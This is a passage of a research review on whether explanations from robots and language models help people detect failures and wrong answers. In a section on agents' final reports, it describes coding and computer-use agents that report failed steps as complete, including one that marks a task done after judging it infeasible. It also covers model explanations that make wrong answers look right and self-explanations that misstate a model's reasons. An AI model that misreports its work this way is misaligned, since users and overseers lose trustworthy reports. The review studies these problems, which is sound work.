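| Blocked a necessary object | 27% | 62% |
| Removed a necessary object | 42% | 84% |
| All scenarios | 27% | 65% |

This is an effect of +38 percentage points, with no detectable difference in the time people took. People who saw the pictures were also more satisfied, trusted the system more and found the task less demanding.

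However, the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers trained each agent in a world that never changed, so that it would fail when they altered one thing. The generated pictures could therefore show that original world, and people could find the cause of the failure by spotting what had changed. In a real home, many things move every day without causing a failure, and a picture of the kitchen as it was yesterday could draw attention to the wrong changes.

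Even here, almost three quarters of people did not identify the cause when the missing object was not part of the recipe. They may have had trouble believing that an agent would fail because of something it did not need.

### A true cause with a false addition

Household robots often combine several kinds of software, any of which may fail. *HEXAR*, a system from January 2026, has a separate explanation program for each part of the robot, such as its planner or navigation software. When a user asks a question, it selects the program best suited to answer. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) compared *HEXAR* with two alternatives. One used a single language model to read all the robot's records, while the other ran every explanation program and merged the results.

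The researchers created 20 situations with a real robot and generated 180 explanations with each method. Three of them then judged whether each explanation named the root cause and whether it contained anything false, without knowing which method had produced it.

| Share of explanations | HEXAR | All programs merged | Single language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
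| Contained a false fact | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Named the root cause with no false fact | 93% | 67% | 66% |

On the first measure alone, merging all the programs looks nearly as good as HEXAR. But about a quarter of the merged explanations named the right cause and also included something false (the first row minus the last). In one case, the robot had not moved because it was plugged into its charger. The merged explanation gave this reason, but added that the plan was wrong because the robot had not gone to the kitchen first. A user might unplug the robot but also waste time rewording a command that was fine.

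Counting only false facts would be just as misleading, because an explanation can avoid them by containing almost nothing. In the one case where HEXAR selected the wrong program, it answered that it did not have enough information. This contained no false claim about the failure but did not help anyone find the cause.

Both scores measure correctness, and neither involves a user. The judges knew the true cause and compared each explanation with it, but a user has to work out the cause from the explanation. The Pepper robot's true sentence about the remote control could pass both tests and still lead Ben to search the other rooms. A user might also notice a false addition and ignore it. Love and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

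### How much harm could these studies have found?

Most of the robot experiments used explanations that researchers had written or checked, so participants had few opportunities to believe something false. Pramanick and colleagues did show people contradictory explanations, but mainly reported participants' opinions of them.

The experiment on cluttered scenes contains one of the few direct signs of harm. One group of 15 received explanations in an older style, which could describe only simple problems of position, not problems caused by a property of the object. Das and Chernova report "adverse effects" on people's understanding of these object-related failures. People with the new explanations had a more significant advantage over this group than over the group with no explanation, which suggests that the older explanations were worse than none. But the discussion gives no direct test between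 those two groups, and the groups were small.

Das and colleagues could have learned more from another experiment, which tested the explanations that their neural network wrote for failures in an unfamiliar office. On average, ten versions of the network produced the right sentence 82% of the time. Their mistakes included confusing an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others, which would suggest the wrong fix.

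In a study of 41 people, one group received explanations from the best version of the network, another received scripted explanations, and a third received none. The first group named causes significantly better than the group without explanations and did not differ significantly from the group with scripted ones. This does not show that the network's explanations were as good as the scripted ones, because each group had at most 15 people. The study also provides little evidence about the effect of wrong explanations, because the analysis combined them with the right ones. Separate results for the failures that the network explained wrongly would have been a useful test of harm.

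The choice of participants also made harm harder to find. Das and colleagues recruited 80 people for their first study but excluded ten who had answered everything correctly before receiving any explanation. This was reasonable in a study of how to help beginners, but it removed the people whose scores could have fallen furthest.

The remaining participants saw their score after every failure, so anyone misled by an explanation could quickly learn to read it differently, but a robot's owner gets no score. When a failure remained unresolved, the Baxter robot could only repeat its explanation. In the first round, nine of the 11 people who always heard the low-detail version failed to put a pen box where it belonged. The box caused the same problem in each of the last two rounds, and nine of the 11 failed each time.

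## Do language models' explanations help people notice wrong answers?

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that when a model is asked to explain an incorrect answer, its explanation can make the answer look right to people and to other models. The explanations often reframed the question or mentioned only details that supported the answer. The human raters disagreed a lot with each other, so the strength of the effect is uncertain.

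Users create the same situation whenever they ask a chatbot to justify a mistake. To find out whether the justification makes the mistake harder to notice, researchers need a comparison group that sees only the answer.

### Exam answers with five kinds of support

Palod and colleagues included such a group. Their maths, physics and chemistry questions came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model whose full reasoning trace users can read. Participants had finished high school, and each judged whether eight answers were right. Four were wrong, and each correct judgement earned a 25-cent bonus.

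There were 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the question and the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace by another model, which is closer to what several leading AI companies show their users
- a one-sided defence of the answer, by a model that had instructions to explain why it was correct
- arguments for and against the answer, by the same model.

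False trust is the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided defence | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
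| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The one-sided defence harmed people on one measure and helped them on two others. People who saw it accepted 3.8 points more of the wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. But their overall accuracy was 4.5 points higher, and their false trust was 3.4 points lower.

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell even though people accepted more wrong answers, because they also accepted many more right ones. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the answer-only group would accept about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 47% of the answers they accepted (54 of 114) would be wrong. With the defence, people would accept 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones, which lowers the share to 44% (58 of 132).

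A reader can work out the acceptance of wrong answers even when a paper gives only the other two rates. If half of the answers are wrong, then

wrong answers accepted = 100 + right answers accepted − 2 × correct judgements

The paper has a second set of acceptance rates for right answers, 60.9% for the answer alone and 75.0% with the defence. With these, the formula gives 53.3% for the answer alone (100 + 60.9 − 107.6) and 58.4% with the defence (100 + 75.0 − 116.6). These results probably differ slightly from the table above because the two sets of figures cover slightly different numbers of people.

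The right measure depends on the consequences of a mistake. Someone who uses a chatbot to check a medicine dose should care most about how many wrong answers they accept. For a student, if rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the share of correct judgements is a better measure.

### Do the results support the paper's conclusions?

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided defences are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw only the answer accepted right answers 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. This gap grew to 16 points with a one-sided defence, and to 21 points with either a reasoning trace or arguments for and against. D-prime, which measures how well people tell right answers from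 wrong ones regardless of how readily they accept answers in general, was slightly higher for the trace (about 0.57) than for arguments for and against (about 0.54).

People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with either the two-sided arguments or the summary than with the answer alone. The paper describes this as true only of the two-sided arguments.

Palod and colleagues also claim in their introduction that traces and defences significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their results false trust is highest for the answer alone. They acknowledge this in a footnote, and suggest that people with limited knowledge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation. That reasonably accounts for the baseline, but it implies that the explanations helped.

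The experiment is too small to settle most of these questions. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. If these judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in how often people accepted wrong answers would be about −10 to +18 points for the defence and about −21 to +7 points for the two-sided arguments. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made several judgements. There is stronger evidence that the defence affected how often people accepted right answers, but the lower end of that interval is just above zero.

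### Why might arguments for and against work?

People accepted right answers 6 points less often and wrong answers 11 points less often with the two-sided arguments than with the one-sided defence. Much of the two-sided arguments' advantage could therefore come from caution, since seeing any list of objections may make people hesitate, whether or not the objections are good.

The objections can be weak. In one example from the study, R1 had correctly solved an integral, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that someone *could* make, such as a sign error that would lead to a different option, but no actual mistake in the solution. A careful reader might notice that such objections are hypothetical and keep trusting the answer. For a wrong answer, the same instructions might produce an objection that names the real mistake.

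Researchers could check this by comparing how often people reject wrong answers when the argument against them identifies the real mistake and when it doesn't. If the rates are equal, the arguments work mainly by making people suspicious.

What people already knew also seems to matter. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem.

| Correct judgements | "I know the answer immediately" | "I cannot solve this" |
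|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| One-sided defence | 76.9% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 57.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 56.7% |

Every kind of explanation seems to have helped people who had no idea of the answer, while none helped those who said they knew it. This fits the idea that an explanation can harm only people who could have judged the answer correctly without it. But Palod and colleagues chose participants who were unlikely to solve the problems, so the figures for people who knew the answer probably rest on very few judgements.

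Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided defences but only 57% of the reasoning traces, even though the traces were at least part of the process that led to R1's answers. The model that wrote the defences had seen only the question and R1's answer, so it had no information about how R1 had reached that answer.

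A trace that made no sense to people was still useful as a warning. They accepted only 36% of the answers when they found the trace unhelpful, compared with 87% when they found it helpful. Their judgements were also correct more often with the unhelpful traces (67% versus 56%). The doctors who read chest X-rays similarly used flaws in an explanation as a clue that the advice was wrong.

### Visual puzzles and law school questions

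Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found very different results for two kinds of reasoning problem. The first was a visual puzzle in which people choose which of eight panels completes a pattern of shapes.

In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing an AI system's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heat map or text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

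| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

After people saw the explanation, their confidence rose by a small but statistically significant amount, but their accuracy did not improve. However, nobody answered a third time without an explanation, so people may have become more confident simply because they had looked at the puzzle again.

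The next experiment compared separate groups of 20 students. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI's answer was wrong on four of them. Cohen and colleagues measured how often students rejected a wrong answer and chose the right panel instead. Students did this 16.2% of the time when they saw Claude's written explanations and 37.5% of the time when they saw a probability for each of the eight options.

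This is weak evidence against written explanations. The differences between the four kinds of AI support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). More importantly, one group got answers and explanations from Claude, while the other got answers and probabilities from a neural network built for these puzzles. The researchers also chose a separate set of puzzles for each group, so that each system would be wrong four times out of ten. Claude's mistakes may simply have been harder to correct.

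To recover from a wrong answer, students also had to find the right one. Students without any AI support solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so many who rejected a wrong answer would then have picked another wrong one. The probabilities may have helped by showing which answer the system ranked second. If the system gave 30% to its own choice and 28% to another panel, a student who doubted the system's choice could consider that other panel next.

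The second kind of problem came from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Another 80 students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions about written arguments. ChatGPT-5 supplied all the AI answers, four of which were wrong.

| What students saw | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
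| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations helped with both right and wrong answers. Compared with the answer alone, they raised recovery by 20 points and agreement with right answers by almost 27 points. The students who saw them also did better than ChatGPT-5, which was right on 60% of the questions, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

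The gain in overall accuracy is large and statistically significant. The evidence on recovery is less certain, because the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy. The two tests used different data, so one of the figures is probably a copying error.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit questions about written arguments, while people have to translate them into shapes and positions to use them on a visual puzzle. They acknowledge that the experiments also differed in the model and the explanations. The difference in explanations may be important. They asked Claude to explain the logic behind its best choice for the puzzles, but asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer option for the LSAT questions.

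An explanation that covers every option is somewhat like arguments for and against. It gives readers the case for the model's choice and comments on the other options, one of which is right whenever the model is wrong. Researchers could test whether this matters by giving some students only the comment on the chosen option. If recovery fell to the level of the answer-only group, the comments on the other options would account for the full explanation's benefit.

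### Finding the faulty step

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of a reasoning trace makes it easier for readers to find a faulty step. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, and inserted a single error into some of the solutions. Fifty people then looked for a faulty step. A false alarm is a report of an error in reasoning that had none.

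| Format | False alarms | Found the faulty step | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Several attempts, showing the majority version | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

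Plain step-by-step reasoning had the best results on both tests. People were slightly more likely to prefer the format with a plan, but found far fewer errors in it. A plan may give readers a sensible outline that still looks right when a later calculation is wrong.

Lim and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the false alarms than the data support. The percentages fit two false alarms in 26 error-free traces for plain reasoning, and five in 24 for the series of smaller problems. A difference of three responses could easily be due to chance. The gap in finding errors between plain reasoning and the plan is much larger, and would correspond to about 21 of 22 compared with 12 of 21.

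The researchers also describe a mismatch between preference and performance for the series of smaller problems. People most often chose this format as the best for locating errors, although it had the most false alarms. But they found 90.5% of the errors in it, so their opinion wasn't far wrong.

Two features of the design limit the comparison. For factual questions, the researchers inserted errors into only two formats, the smaller problems and the template, so these had a different mix of errors from the other four. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and could have found a faulty step by comparing it with a correct version. A person with a single trace can't do this.

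### Code, citations and evidence

People can check an answer against its source instead of judging whether the reasoning sounds right. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a chatbot's claims about visitors to an online shop. One group of 30 people saw only the claims. Another saw the code behind them and its output. A third saw panels showing each step of the calculation in plain form, which the researchers call citations.

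In the first experiment, people rated claims as more accurate with code or citations than without, but every claim was correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether people notice mistakes. The second experiment, with 90 new people, included four wrong claims among ten. Participants rated each claim from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

| What people saw | Rating of correct claims | Rating of wrong claims |
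|---|---|---|
| Claims only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citations, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The citations seem to have worked extremely well, but the system also marked every wrong claim and the mismatched figure in red. People could reject a claim because of its colour without reading the calculation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the citations from the effect of telling people which claims were wrong. A real checking system would also miss some errors, and people might then trust an unmarked mistake more than they would without the system.

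The code is a better test of explanation because it had no marks. People who saw it rated correct claims higher and wrong claims lower than people who saw only the claims. This is good evidence that the code helped them tell correct claims from wrong ones, although on average they were still undecided about the wrong claims. Only three of the 30 described their coding skills as advanced or expert.

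The wrong claims were of two kinds, and code probably helped people more with the first. In the first kind, the chatbot misreported a correct result. For example, it claimed that the shop had over 2,000 times as many sessions from the United States as from Colombia, while the output gave 1,844. People could catch this by comparing two numbers. In the second kind, the code left out a step. The chatbot claimed that 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70 came from email, but the code had counted people of all ages. To catch this, people had to notice something missing, which people who saw the apartment formula had failed to do. Law and colleagues averaged the two kinds together, so it is unclear how often people caught the second.

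In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants factual claims, each with an AI system's verdict, how certain the system was, and two source documents they could open. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain.

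| What people saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People given explanations were much less likely to open all the documents. This is direct evidence that an explanation can lead people to check less, as the idea of harmful reassurance predicts. But checking less didn't clearly lead to more mistakes. The groups did not differ significantly in their use of either wrong or right verdicts.

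One reason may be that the explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so people could learn the main points without opening both. Some participants also said they could spot errors in the system's logic by reading the explanation. However, the experiment doesn't rule out harm. If the judgements are treated as independent, verdict explanations could have changed the use of wrong verdicts by anything from a decrease of about 4 points to an increase of about 12.

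Warren and colleagues had expected the uncertainty explanations to work best because they highlight conflicts in the evidence. But some people found them hard to follow, and one called the AI "very contradictory and confused". In one confusing case, the system judged a claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as was invested in building it. One document had a headline denying that a professor had said this. According to the explanation, the headline made the system more certain that the claim was false, but a phrase in the same headline made it less certain because the phrase matched the wording of the claim.

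No sensible reader would count half of a denial as support, but the explanation may correctly describe how the software responded to the words. If so, the confusion reflects a real weakness in the system. A reader who understood this would have good reason to distrust the verdict, while others might just conclude that the explanation was badly written.

### Do models describe their own behaviour correctly?

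Users can't always check an answer against an outside source, and they often ask the model why it gave that answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanation helps predict the model's later answers. They showed 18 language models short descriptions, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and asked each for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. They then changed one or two details and had five other models predict each model's new judgement, first without the explanation and then with it.

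The researchers divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, the normalised gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by about 4 to 11 percentage points (normalised gains of 11% to 37%). A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own behaviour that an outsider lacks. The finding contrasts with cases like Claude's account of carrying the 1, which did not match how it had added two numbers.

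But Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next judgement wrong after reading them. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men, so it can't have based its choices on the principle it gave.

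These results concern whether explanations are correct, and don't show that people would benefit from them. The predictors were language models, and people may read the same text differently. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* compared people's ratings of explanations with models' ratings and found no significant correlation. Mayne and colleagues also tested a model's judgements in general, rather than its explanations of its own mistakes.

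### Failures that the final report leaves out

The Pepper robot's explanation at least made clear that the robot had failed. Language models working as agents on long computer tasks often report success after failing a task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested agents that had to keep building on their own code, and examined 2,157 of their final reports. In 52% of the steps that failed, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failed check or missing requirement. Two Claude models named such a problem in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, and no other model did so in more than 37%.

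Such a report can accurately describe what the agent did and still be wrong about the task. Agents typically stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed. But an agent that misreads its instructions will write tests that match the misreading. It can then truthfully report that the code passes its tests, and a user who relies on that report will miss the failure.

In other cases, the agent's own record contained signs of a problem. During one task, the agent Claude Fable 5.1 judged 11 pieces of code acceptable after a checking program it had written flagged them. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, quotes similar cases. One agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then marked the task as done.

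*CURA* covered 361 tasks, 71 of which failed. Statements about changing course, such as a decision to undo something and try another approach, appeared in 83% of the failed runs and 45% of the successful ones. This difference is partly due to failed runs being longer. The rate of such statements still had some value as a warning. If one failed run and one successful run were picked at random, the rate would be higher in the failed run about 76% of the time.

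A reader who sees only the final report can't see where the agent changed course, which is a clue that the run may have failed. But a reader who took every change of course as a sign of failure would doubt almost half of the successful runs. To find out which is worse for users, researchers could show people the finished work from successful and failed runs and ask whether the task was complete. One group would see only the work, a second would also see the agent's final report, and a third would see the work, the report and the points where the agent changed course. If the second group missed more failures than the first, the reports would be harmful, and the third group's results would show whether including the changes of course undoes that harm.

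## Can people tell when an explanation has confused them?

A proper test of understanding needs failures with known causes, a comparison group and often hundreds of people. It would be much easier to ask users whether an explanation made sense, or to use a camera to detect puzzled faces. Either method might identify someone like Carla, who could not see how the robot had missed the remote and knew that she was stuck. Ben would be harder to identify, because he felt sure that someone had taken the remote away.

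### Five weeks with a robot on the ward

Most studies measure people's understanding of a system within minutes of their first encounter with it. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants for five weeks while they worked alongside a robot in a rehabilitation unit. The robot patrolled the patients' rooms and sent an alert to the staff's phones if it detected someone lying on the floor, a person standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open.

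The staff answered the same questionnaire before and after a hands-on tutorial, and then weekly if they were on shift. It had six multiple-choice questions, such as what the robot does after a closed-door alarm and how it detects a closed door. After each answer, they rated how sure they were from 1 to 7. Gebellí and colleagues used the share of right answers to measure tested understanding and the ratings to measure claimed understanding, both scaled from 0 to 1.

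They also separated what each person had had a chance to learn from what they had not. The tutorial explained how to respond to an alert, for example, and anyone on the ward could watch what the robot did after an alarm. But to learn how it detects a closed door, people had to press a button marked "explain me more" during an alert. These are the average scores of the 19 people who answered both before and after the tutorial:

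| | Claimed understanding | Tested understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Features the tutorial covered | 0.14 before, 0.53 after | 0.13 before, 0.42 after |
| Features it did not cover | 0.16 before, 0.41 after | 0.24 before, 0.30 after |

People became much more confident about features that nobody had explained to them, but their test scores on these features rose only slightly, and the rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Everyone attended the tutorial, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the robot or answering the questions a second time.

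The two measures also diverged as people used the system. Gebellí and colleagues compared scores on 67 later questionnaires with how many hours each person had been logged in to the robot's app.

| Correlation with hours of use | Claimed understanding | Tested understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Features people could have learned about | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Features they could not have learned about | 0.30 | −0.40 |

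Even for features that people could have learned about, only the claims clearly rose with use. For the other features, heavier users were surer of their answers and more often wrong. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot did not work as people intuitively expected, and that nothing corrected their guesses. For example, the robot assumes a door is closed when it can find no path into the room. Someone who believes it recognises a closed door by the handle will see it report closed doors day after day, which seems to confirm the belief. A person who knew about the path check might suspect a false alarm when a bed blocks an open doorway.

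The staff also said where their knowledge came from. "I guess it" was still a common answer among people who rated their understanding as middling, so a middling rating did not necessarily mean they had partly learned how the robot worked.

The negative correlation is weaker evidence than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The 67 questionnaires came from at most 31 people, and the score for features that people could not have learned about was usually based on just two questions. People who pressed the button for an explanation also left this comparison, so the heavy users who remained may have been less curious. When Gebellí and colleagues compared people in their first week with people who had worked beside the robot for at least a month, tested understanding of these features went from 0.20 to 0.17. Both scores are about what guessing among five options would produce, so there may have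 been no real decline. Claimed understanding rose from 0.27 to 0.45, but this change was not significant either (p = 0.12).

The study compared people with more and less experience of the robot, not people given different explanations, so it cannot show that an explanation made anyone overconfident. But it shows that a manufacturer could see users' claimed understanding rise for weeks without users learning any more about how the robot works.

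### When does confidence follow accuracy?

Confidence would still be useful if people were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained software agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people saw moments from the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and chose which goal the agent was pursuing. A random guess had a 25% chance of being right.

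Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards it expected over its next 40 steps
- a sentence describing its next action
- a heat map of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action.

After each answer, people rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The table combines the two lowest ratings and the two highest.

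| Share of right answers | Overall | When unconfident | When neutral | When confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53% | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| Reward forecast | 35% | 35% | 33% | 37% |
| Next action | 29% | 33% | 29% | 28% |
| Heat map | 23% | 18% | 25% | 24% |

With the video, people's confidence modestly predicted their accuracy, although 43% of their confident answers were still wrong. With the other three, confidence barely predicted accuracy. After reading the agent's next action, people felt confident about 220 of their 400 answers, but they were only about as accurate as if they had guessed.

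Confidence and accuracy were probably unrelated for the next-action sentence. Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell at each higher level of confidence, but the apparent decline comes from nine answers at the bottom of the scale and 48 at the top. At the three middle levels, accuracy was between 28.6% and 29.7%.

One reason may be that the sentence contained too little information about the goal. A ghost-eating agent and a dot-eating agent can both turn left. If nearly everyone is guessing, right answers are mostly luck, so confidence can't predict them well. The same thing probably happened in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, where ratings were barely related to scores when the heat maps were poor. But this doesn't justify the high confidence, because people with good insight would have noticed that they were guessing.

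Overall ratings were no better for choosing between explanations. People rated how well each explanation helped them understand the goal on a five-point scale. The video scored 3.56 and the next-action sentence 3.50, although people were right almost twice as often with the video. The reward forecast had the lowest rating, 3.01, but the second-highest accuracy. Much of its success came from one goal, losing a life. Only the agent with that goal expected negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign.

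Everyone in the study saw explanations, so the study can't show whether any explanation made people worse at identifying the goal than they would have been without one.

### A better questionnaire

Researchers often make up their own rating questions, and bad wording could explain why ratings do not match test results. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a more careful scale for how well people feel they can predict a system. They started with 60 candidate statements, asked experts and potential users to review them, and kept six, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

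They first validated the scale with 200 people and an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The system had five versions, which differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent its answers were. People gave higher ratings to more predictable versions, and six of the ten comparisons between versions were statistically significant. The ratings also agreed closely with an existing questionnaire about how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems. So the scale measures how predictable a system feels to people, and that feeling can respond to how predictable the system really is.

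In a second study, Schuff and colleagues compared the ratings with a test. Another 200 people saw 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had classified as positive or negative, then predicted how it would classify new sentences. The program added up scores for individual words and made odd mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive.

The correlation between people's ratings and the accuracy of their predictions was 0.05, so a researcher who knew only someone's rating would have learned almost nothing about how well that person could predict the program. Two other results also show how the measures can come apart:

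- Some people saw the importance of each word as a heat map and others saw the same information as a bar chart. The heat map led to higher ratings, but the format made no detectable difference to accuracy.
- Some people saw a version of the program with random noise in its word scores. They predicted its verdicts less accurately, but did not give it detectably lower ratings. With 25 people in each noisy group, a drop of half a point on the seven-point scale could easily have gone unnoticed.

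Schuff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ratings predict accuracy, but this is true only in a statistical model that also accounts for people's trust in the program and several other factors. People who trusted the program more tended to rate it as more predictable but predict it less accurately, so trust may have hidden a weak positive relationship between ratings and accuracy. A manufacturer that wanted to use the ratings in this way would also have to measure trust, and the ratings would still be only a weak guide to accuracy.

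People noticed unpredictability in the imaginary shape sorter but not in the review program. Schuff and colleagues suggest that this is because people already have an opinion about whether a review is positive, and may mistake it for knowledge of what the program will output. Nobody has a prior opinion about whether a red triangle belongs in class A. If they are right, people's ratings will be least reliable for familiar tasks, such as finding a remote control on a table. A person's own opinion would be an especially poor guide to what the system will do when it fails.

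### Reading confusion from a face

Naoum and colleagues tried to detect confusion without asking people about it. They used recordings of the 55 people who had helped a Baxter robot fill a shelf in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, and worked as follows:

1. Commercial software scored each person's face for 48 emotions, including confusion. A score from 0 to 1 represents how likely an observer would be to see that emotion in the face.
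2. The researchers divided each failure into phases. The robot failed, then explained the failure, and then asked the person for help. They call this last phase the resolution.
3. If the confusion score was above 0.7 during the resolution, a simple rule labelled the person confused.
4. The rule also labelled the person confused if the score had risen by 0.05 during the failure or the explanation and did not fall back by 0.05 at the resolution, or if it rose by 0.05 during the resolution itself.

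Suppose someone's score rises from 0.30 to 0.40 during the explanation. If it is 0.32 when the robot asks for help, the rule treats the confusion as resolved, but if it is 0.38, the rule labels the person confused. Naoum and colleagues chose both thresholds by watching the recordings and trying different values, and they report that the results are not very sensitive to them.

They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict this label before the robot gives its explanation. The program used the type of failure, whether the robot was about to give less detail than last time, and measurements of the person's face, gaze and gestures, some from the current failure and some from the person's reaction to the previous failure of the same type. To check whether it worked on new people, the researchers trained it on 54 participants, tested it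 on the remaining one, and repeated this for every participant.

The program, a random forest, predicted the label correctly in 89.5% of 439 cases. The rule had labelled only 20.5% of the cases confused, so a program that always answered "not confused" would have been right 79.5% of the time. The random forest made about half as many mistakes as that program would have, so people's reactions and the type of failure contained information about the label.

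### A robot that adjusts its explanations

Naoum and colleagues use these predictions to decide how much detail a robot should give when it explains a failure. The robot starts with its most detailed explanation. At each later failure, it predicts whether less detail would confuse the person, and gives less if it wouldn't. Otherwise, it predicts whether the same amount of detail would also confuse them. If so, it gives more detail, and if not, it gives the same amount.

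No robot has used this method with people in the study. The researchers applied it to the existing recordings and compared its advice with the labels:

| Advice from the method | What the robot had done | Cases | Labelled confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give more detail | Gave the same or less | 56 | 50 |
| Give the same detail | Gave the same | 13 | 1 |
| Give less detail | Gave less | 49 | 2 |
| Give less detail | Gave the same | 321 | 37 |

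The method advised more detail in 56 cases, and the rule had labelled the person confused in 50 of them. Naoum and colleagues infer that following the advice could have reduced the confusion. But the robot in the recordings never gave more detail than it had given before, so the result shows only that the method can predict some of the labels, not whether more detail would have helped.

The method also missed many cases of confusion. It advised less detail in 39 of the 90 cases labelled confused. In 37 of those 39, the person had looked confused even though the robot had not shortened its explanation, so they seem unlikely to have needed a shorter one.

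### What does the label measure?

Some evidence suggests that the labels reflect real difficulty. In the first round, the rule labelled people as confused least often when the robot could not pick up an object, a problem that everyone resolved. In the second round, it labelled people as confused more often if they had received only low- or medium-detail explanations than if they had started with high-detail ones.

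However, the scores of most people labelled confused rose only when the robot asked for help. They did not look more confused during the failure or the explanation. They may have been unsure what to do rather than what had gone wrong, so a clearer request might have helped them more than a fuller explanation of the failure.

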